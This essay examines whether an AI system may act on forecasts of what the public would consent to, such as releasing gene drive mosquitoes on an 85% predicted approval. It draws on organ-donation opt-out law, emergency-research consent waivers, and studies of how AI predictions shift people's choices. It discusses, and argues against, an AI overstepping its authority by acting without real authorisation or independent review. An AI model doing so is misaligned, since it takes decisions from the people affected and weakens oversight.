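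People can also die during the time it takes to ask. Esvelt (2025), who first proposed using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build gene drives, calls even one day of unnecessary delay in fighting malaria "a moral catastrophe" in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*. Mali, a country of about 22 million people, had 14,328 malaria deaths in 2024, according to *Awareness, Risk Perceptions and Acceptability of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes for Malaria Control* (Diarra, Sogodogo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a region of 200,000 people would lose about 130 residents a year. If gene drive mosquitoes would end malaria there, about that many people could die during a year of consultation, and about 30 during three months, so anyone who insists on asking first has to explain why consultation is worth the delay.

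### What the institutions rely on

One way to test whether a practice rests on predicted agreement is to change the prediction and see whether the permission changes.

Even a very favourable forecast of what people would agree to doesn't always give permission to act. The American rule would forbid enrolling cardiac arrest patients without consent in a trial that offered them no prospect of benefit, even if researchers knew that 95% of them would gladly join. English law requires express consent for face donation, so surgeons couldn't take a face from someone who had stayed silent, even if a poll found that 90% of English adults would donate theirs.

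Some of the precedents don't require a prediction that people would agree. Midtgaard and Albertsen's defence of opt-out donation, for example, would still hold if a poll went against it, because it rests on patients' needs. American review boards don't have to predict agreement before waiving consent, although the FDA said it would not consider a waiver where people would refuse if asked.

The emergency exception for ordinary treatment is the closest precedent for an AI acting on predicted verdicts. But the patient's probable agreement is only one of the exception's three conditions, and a signed card refusing treatment, like Georgette Malette's, overrides it.

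Gill's argument that opt-out makes fewer mistakes depends on a forecast, but it applies where a hospital needs a default for a person who can no longer answer. A region with malaria needs a default too, since leaving the mosquitoes alone is also a choice with victims. But its residents can still answer, so they can decide for themselves instead of relying on a default or a forecast.

Where these institutions use predicted agreement, they treat it as one condition among several. A defender can therefore propose that an AI system should act only when the forecast is favourable, the benefit is large and the other conditions hold too. This is a better argument, but it works only if those other conditions carry over to AI. Any doubts about the original practices also apply to it. If den Hartogh and MacKay are right that opt-out laws often fail to respect the dead person's authority, the fact that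 many countries have such laws doesn't justify a similar policy for AI.

### Authorisation one level up

Someone with public authority authorised each of these practices, rather than a hospital acting on its own. Parliaments passed the English and Dutch opt-out laws, and Swiss voters approved opt-out in a referendum. The FDA is not an elected body, but it answered public comments before it issued the rule on emergency research. In each case, people actually decided, through a real procedure, when others may act without asking, even though the individual donor or patient may have agreed to nothing.

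Suppose that in 2015, analysts at an English hospital had correctly predicted that Parliament would adopt opt-out organ donation by 2020, and the surgeons had immediately started taking organs on that basis. Many of the donors would probably have agreed, but the surgeons would still have had no authority to take their organs. They also wouldn't have known the law's terms, such as which people it would exclude, because the analysts had predicted only that some opt-out law would pass.

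A vote can also settle a question that is too close to forecast. The Dutch lower house passed its opt-out bill by 75 votes to 74, so one absence could have changed the result. The rules make the count decisive whether or not the Dutch people favoured the bill by the same margin. Legislators can also reverse what they have authorised, as Brazil's did when they abolished presumed consent.

An AI system could receive authority in the same way. A town council might let it adjust traffic lights according to what it predicts residents prefer, within fixed limits and with a yearly review. A legislature could approve rules for cutting off electricity before any storm arrives, much as MacKay's Dr Herrera should ask his patient about blood before the operation. The system's predictions would then fill in the details of a decision people had already made. This seems to me the right way to make decisions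 that are too many or too urgent for the public to make individually, because the public can still decide about the type of case.

Predicted authorisation is circular. If a system predicts that the public would, if asked, allow it to act on its forecasts, it can't treat that prediction as permission without already assuming that it may act on forecasts. Similarly, if a bank doubts that a stranger may sign cheques for a customer, the stranger can't remove the doubt by signing a letter of permission in the customer's name.

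Authorisation by a legislature isn't the consent of each citizen, and the people on the losing side may have strong complaints. It also applies only within the legislature's borders, which is a serious limit when the decision concerns mosquitoes, since they can cross them.

### Answers that people don't have yet

An AI system can predict a familiar choice by studying how people have chosen before, but it has much less evidence when nobody has considered the options.

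Diarra and colleagues' survey in Mali shows the difficulty. Between August and November 2025, interviewers questioned 874 heads of household in the capital, Bamako, and in villages in the Koulikoro region. Only 18% had heard of genetically modified mosquitoes. After a short, neutral explanation, 77% of those who answered the question said they would accept the mosquitoes.

That 77% sounds close to the 85% in the gene drive example, but most people attached conditions. They wanted assurances that the mosquitoes would cause no unforeseen harm, and they wanted researchers to test them first in a confined setting. Only 36% believed the technology was fully safe. The explanation also didn't distinguish gene drives from sterile males, which can't spread a gene. A system that released an untested gene drive because 77% had said yes would be ignoring the conditions most people had attached. The survey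 covered only heads of household, so a forecaster can learn little from it about the other people in their homes.

Asking people can also produce options that the forecaster hadn't considered. *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to reduce Lyme disease on the American islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard by releasing mice with inherited immunity. The researchers consulted islanders before starting experiments. The islanders' preferences led the team to try to use only DNA from the local species of mouse, which ruled out a gene drive, and their questions revealed possible ecological effects that the researchers hadn't thought of. A system that had correctly predicted that islanders would approve the first plan would have missed these preferences and possible effects.

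### Errors that fall on everyone at once

Families often misjudge what patients want, and medicine tolerates their mistakes partly because somebody has to decide. Each mistake also affects only one patient. Suppose a forecaster is right 95% of the time. If hospitals use it for 1,000 patients, it will misjudge about 50, and staff may notice a pattern and correct it. But if a government uses it for one decision about 200,000 people, there is a 5% chance that all of them will get a policy the public would have rejected.

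The average share of people affected is the same in both cases. But the government's mistake happens all at once, before anyone can learn from it, and with a gene drive it may be permanent. Using the same system in 20 regions wouldn't necessarily spread the risk, because it might make the same error about people's fears everywhere. Even different models can make the same mistake, as when all six simulations of the Shin-Kori panel produced the wrong result.

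### Predictions that change the choice

A forecast can also affect what it forecasts. An election forecast, for example, may bring out supporters of the underdog. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, found that people changed their choices because an AI had supposedly made a prediction, even though they didn't know what the prediction was.

Their experiment used Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The prediction had already fixed the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. But a person who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may expect $3 from taking only Box B and $1 from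 taking both.

Naito and Shirado ran four studies with 1,305 people. In the first two, a control group faced the same boxes, but a random device decided what went into Box B. The third used imagined situations, such as a job interview, and added predictions by human experts.

| Study | Who or what made the prediction | Share who gave up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | AI | 41.0% |
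| 1 | Nobody (random wheel) | 26.0% |
| 2 (601 people) | AI, without a chat beforehand | 45.0% |
| 2 | AI, after a short chat | 42.0% |
| 2 | Nobody (random device) | 15.3% |
| 3 (303 people) | AI | 26.7% |
| 3 | Human expert | 36.6% |
| 3 | Nobody | 10.6% |

Across the first two studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Yet the AI wasn't predicting anything, and the researchers told participants nothing about its accuracy. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the result. Human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI, so a government's own forecasters might influence people in the same way.

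In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result of each. The AI always predicted that people in one group would take both boxes and that people in the other would take only Box B. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who kept finding Box B empty had good reason to start taking both, which would explain the rise. But someone who looked only at the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting what people would do.

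In the group that the AI always predicted would take both boxes, 30.6% still took only Box B in the last round. Naito and Shirado treat this as a lasting effect of the AI because it is twice the 15.3% in the second study's control group. But 30.6% is much closer to the 26% in the first study's control group, so the evidence that the effect lasts is weaker than the evidence that it occurs.

These were private choices about a few dollars, and citizens may behave differently when a policy is at stake. But a system that acts on predicted verdicts would, as with the boxes, fix the outcome before people had chosen. A resident who believes the system has correctly predicted that she will accept the mosquitoes may not bother to form a view or go to a meeting. Her silence would seem to confirm the forecast. Keeping the forecast secret would make objecting harder, and it might not help, since the participants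 didn't know what the AI had predicted either.

### The safeguards

Organ donation and emergency research both have safeguards around guesses about what people would consent to, though neither has all of them. The comparison with AI depends on whether these safeguards still work when the public is conscious, the act affects everyone together, and the same system both makes the prediction and acts on it.

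| Safeguard | What it does for donors or patients | What happens when an AI acts for a public |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ask the person | Limits acting without an answer to people who can't give one | Fails, except where seconds count |
| Narrow scope | Confines the practice to familiar transplants or a single trial | Survives if somebody other than the AI sets the limits |
| Benefit to the person affected | Stops researchers from using a patient purely for the good of others | Weakens, because an act can help most people and harm some |
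| Individual exit | Lets a person register a refusal, wear a bracelet or leave a trial | Fails when the act changes a shared environment |
| A relative's objection | Gives someone who may know the person a chance to stop the act | Has no close equivalent |
| Independent review | Makes researchers convince people who don't run the trial | Fails if the AI judges its own forecast |
| Disclosure | Tells people about the rule or trial in advance | Survives, but people who know can usually also answer |
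| Later notice | Tells patients or families what happened and lets survivors leave | Survives as information, though there may be nothing to leave |
| Power to stop | Lets monitors end a trial and legislators repeal a law | Survives if people can reverse the act and the AI can't block them |

A collective act isn't ruled out just because individuals can't opt out of it. Towns already treat their water without asking each resident, and some research also goes ahead without everyone's consent. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, reviews the World Health Organization's 2014 guidance on testing modified mosquitoes. Under that guidance, researchers need consent from people whose blood they test, but living near a release site doesn't by itself give someone a right to refuse the release. Defenders of AI acting for a society can fairly cite this as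 a precedent for acting without everyone's consent.

The guidance instead calls for government permission and community authorisation, which means giving residents ways to grant or withhold agreement. Neither is a forecast of what residents would decide. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* notes that the guidelines still don't explain clearly how researchers should seek a community's acceptance. This is a reason to develop better procedures, and AI might help with them. When residents have no recognised way to refuse, they may invent one. In 2016, people in Florida put "no consent" signs on their lawns to oppose a trial of modified mosquitoes.

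A relative's objection is harder to replace, because a relative may remember a conversation that no register contains. A member of parliament or a charity can speak for thousands of people but usually knows nothing about what most of them have said in private. Their objections therefore can't replace a relative's, though they are useful for other reasons, such as bringing a conflict into the open.

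Independent review matters most when whoever forecasts the verdict also acts on it. Like the Ohio coroner's office that avoided looking for objections, a system built to complete a project has a reason to accept a favourable forecast too quickly. The system may also choose how the question is worded, which options are offered and how the imagined discussion is set up, all of which can change the answer. Singh notes that researchers and sponsors may have a conflict of interest even when they run ordinary consultations, which is why one expert group recommended outside ethics advisers. A check by a second copy of the same AI system would add little, since it would probably make the same mistakes.

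### The gene drive release

Suppose the system releases its mosquitoes based on the 85% forecast. The residents are awake, so it can't justify acting without their consent by saying that nobody could ask them. The decision also isn't urgent in the way a cardiac arrest is. More people would die during a delay, but the mosquitoes take many generations to spread, and they could still work after a few months of consultation.

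The region is also too small a unit for consent. Esvelt warns that a self-propagating drive will eventually affect everyone who lives alongside the target species. Even a perfect forecast for the 200,000 people wouldn't cover those in the next province or country, and no regional authority can consent for them.

Lanzaro and Kormos dispute how hard such a drive would be to contain. In their *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”* (2025), they accuse Esvelt of fearmongering and argue that researchers could safely test one on remote ocean islands, where the mosquitoes are genetically isolated. But they agree that the finished product should spread well beyond its release site, because that makes it cheap and lets it reach villages without good roads. Even if they are right about islands, a release on the African mainland would not stay within one region.

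The release would benefit most residents by reducing malaria, but the 30,000 people who would refuse couldn't opt out, because they can't avoid the mosquitoes. The system could announce the release beforehand, but if it can reach everyone to do that, it can usually ask them whether they agree. If it told residents only afterwards, they couldn't do anything about it.

Burkina Faso shows the value of being able to stop. Target Malaria had official approvals and the host villages' agreement to release mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reported that the team released about 16,000 males on 11 August 2025. A week later the authorities suspended the work, and on 22 August the government announced it had ended the project. A forecaster who saw those approvals in July would have had good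 reason to expect continued support.

The government could still prevent further releases, and the mosquitoes already released had no gene drive to spread their genes. If they had carried a self-propagating drive, the order might have come 11 days too late. Esvelt knows of only one well-demonstrated way to recall such a drive: releasing a second drive that overwrites the first. The order is also weak evidence of what the public wanted, because AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the government as military rulers.

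### A smaller, reversible release

Suppose the system has a forecast that 85% of the people on one island would accept mice immune to Lyme disease. This is close to the real plan for Nantucket, where the mice would carry antibody genes but no gene drive. Buchthal and colleagues expect the trait to fade over decades. If islanders changed their minds, they could trap the mice and bring back wild ones. The researchers would first run a trial on a small, mostly uninhabited island.

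| Safeguard | Self-spreading mosquitoes | Immune mice on one island |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ask the person | Fails | Fails |
| Narrow scope | Fails | Passes |
| Benefit to the person affected | Passes for most, if the drive works | Passes for most, if the immunity works |
| Individual exit | Fails | Fails |
| A relative's objection | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Independent review | Possible, but many countries need it | Possible locally, with results from a trial |
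| Disclosure | Possible, but across a continent | Easy |
| Later notice | Gives information only | Gives islanders time to demand removal |
| Power to stop | Very weak after release | Reasonable, though removal takes work |

The mouse project passes more of the tests because a mistake would affect fewer people, who could correct much of it. Removing the mice might not undo every effect on the hawks and other animals that eat them, so reversibility is a matter of degree. But if an AI system had to carry out one of these projects based on a forecast, the mouse project would clearly be the better choice.

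The same features make it easier to ask the islanders. CBS News' *Scientists focus on genetically engineering mice to cut Lyme disease transmission* reports that researchers had presented the project at ten public meetings, and that Esvelt promised the team would drop it if the islanders said no. Each island has a steering committee that includes a vocal sceptic, according to *Driving towards ecotechnologies*. An independent board would report on the trial, and the community would then decide.

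Malcolm MacNab, who chaired Nantucket's Board of Health, could probably have made a good guess at what the islanders wanted. In MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme*, he said the board could make a rational decision, but it wouldn't be fair to do so. He also thought the project would fail unless the island accepted it. Buchthal and colleagues treat the release as a question of "civic governance rather than informed consent", because no resident can opt out. So even in the more favourable case, the people involved didn't think a good guess could replace the islanders' own decision.

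Local gene drives might bring some of these advantages to malaria control. Esvelt favours a "daisy drive", a chain of genetic elements in which each helps the next to spread. The first element has no such help, so the elements disappear one by one over the generations and the drive stops. Only communities in the trial area would then need to agree. Lanzaro and Kormos reply that local drives can behave unpredictably and would need repeated releases, which are too expensive for a disease that kills half a million people a year in sub-Saharan Africa. If they are right, the version that is easiest to authorise may also save the fewest lives, and a forecast of approval doesn't remove this drawback of insisting on safeguards.

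### Whether prediction can replace taking part

Some critics think better forecasts would not solve the problem. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise AI systems that treat other people as a fixed part of the world to predict. They argue that prediction can't replace participation, for two independent reasons: people adapt to the system in ways that past data don't reveal, and a decision may be illegitimate even if the prediction behind it is right.

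They illustrate the first with an example in which competing AI systems make phantom restaurant reservations for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. People could also adapt to a system that acts on predicted verdicts. If residents knew that the system read their messages to judge opposition to the mosquitoes, a group that wanted a new clinic might exaggerate its opposition to get a better offer.

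A defender can fairly answer the claim that prediction is impossible by pointing out that voters also bluff and legislators also fail to foresee how people will respond. But voting limits how much exaggeration can achieve, because even the angriest voter has only one vote. A legislature can also hear from people suffering under a bad law and change it. An AI system would need comparable limits and a way to find out that it was wrong.

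The second reason is legitimacy. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people affected by an important decision need to be able to contribute what they know, demand reasons and challenge the result. Without this, they may resist even a policy they would have approved, as MacNab feared. The system could predict that resistance too and act only where people would accept being left out, as some would, at least for traffic lights. But a person who says now that she doesn't mind can change her mind next year, so she still needs a way to say so.

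Trivedi and colleagues also consider the reply that one well-aligned system would be safer than many competing institutions, which can deadlock or collude. They accept that institutions fail in these ways, but argue that a single system would still have to operate among people and organisations that respond to it, and that nothing would check it if its values were slightly wrong.

Revel and Pénigaud question whether there is a public will to predict. In their example, seven voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, B, A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, B wins by nine points to eight. The voters' rankings are the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't name the winner without choosing a voting rule.

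A defender could reply that the AI should predict the result under the rule the society already uses, which would give a definite answer that the AI could predict accurately. But that rule gives authority to votes that people cast, so the defender has to explain why the votes are unnecessary.

Revel and Pénigaud give further reasons not to let an AI system's summary of opinion bind anyone. Voters can see that each person gets one vote, but they can't see how a language model weighs what each person wrote. A model can't be held accountable for a decision as an official can. And if people come to regard the system as far wiser than they are, nobody may feel qualified to disagree with it. Revel and Pénigaud would use such summaries to help a public discover what it thinks, and leave binding decisions to institutions that people can challenge.

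Defenders can answer some of these objections. Many voters don't understand how their electoral system turns votes into seats, and a minister could remain answerable for a decision that an AI system made. A system could also publish its forecast and plan, then wait 60 days before acting. If enough residents objected, the matter would go to a vote. This proposal is much more attractive because it uses the forecast to decide which questions need everyone's attention. A legislature would still have to set it up, and residents would have to know that their silence counted as consent, which many people in opt-out countries don't know. The gene drive would probably still go to a vote if 10,000 objections were enough to force one, since the system forecasts 30,000 refusals.
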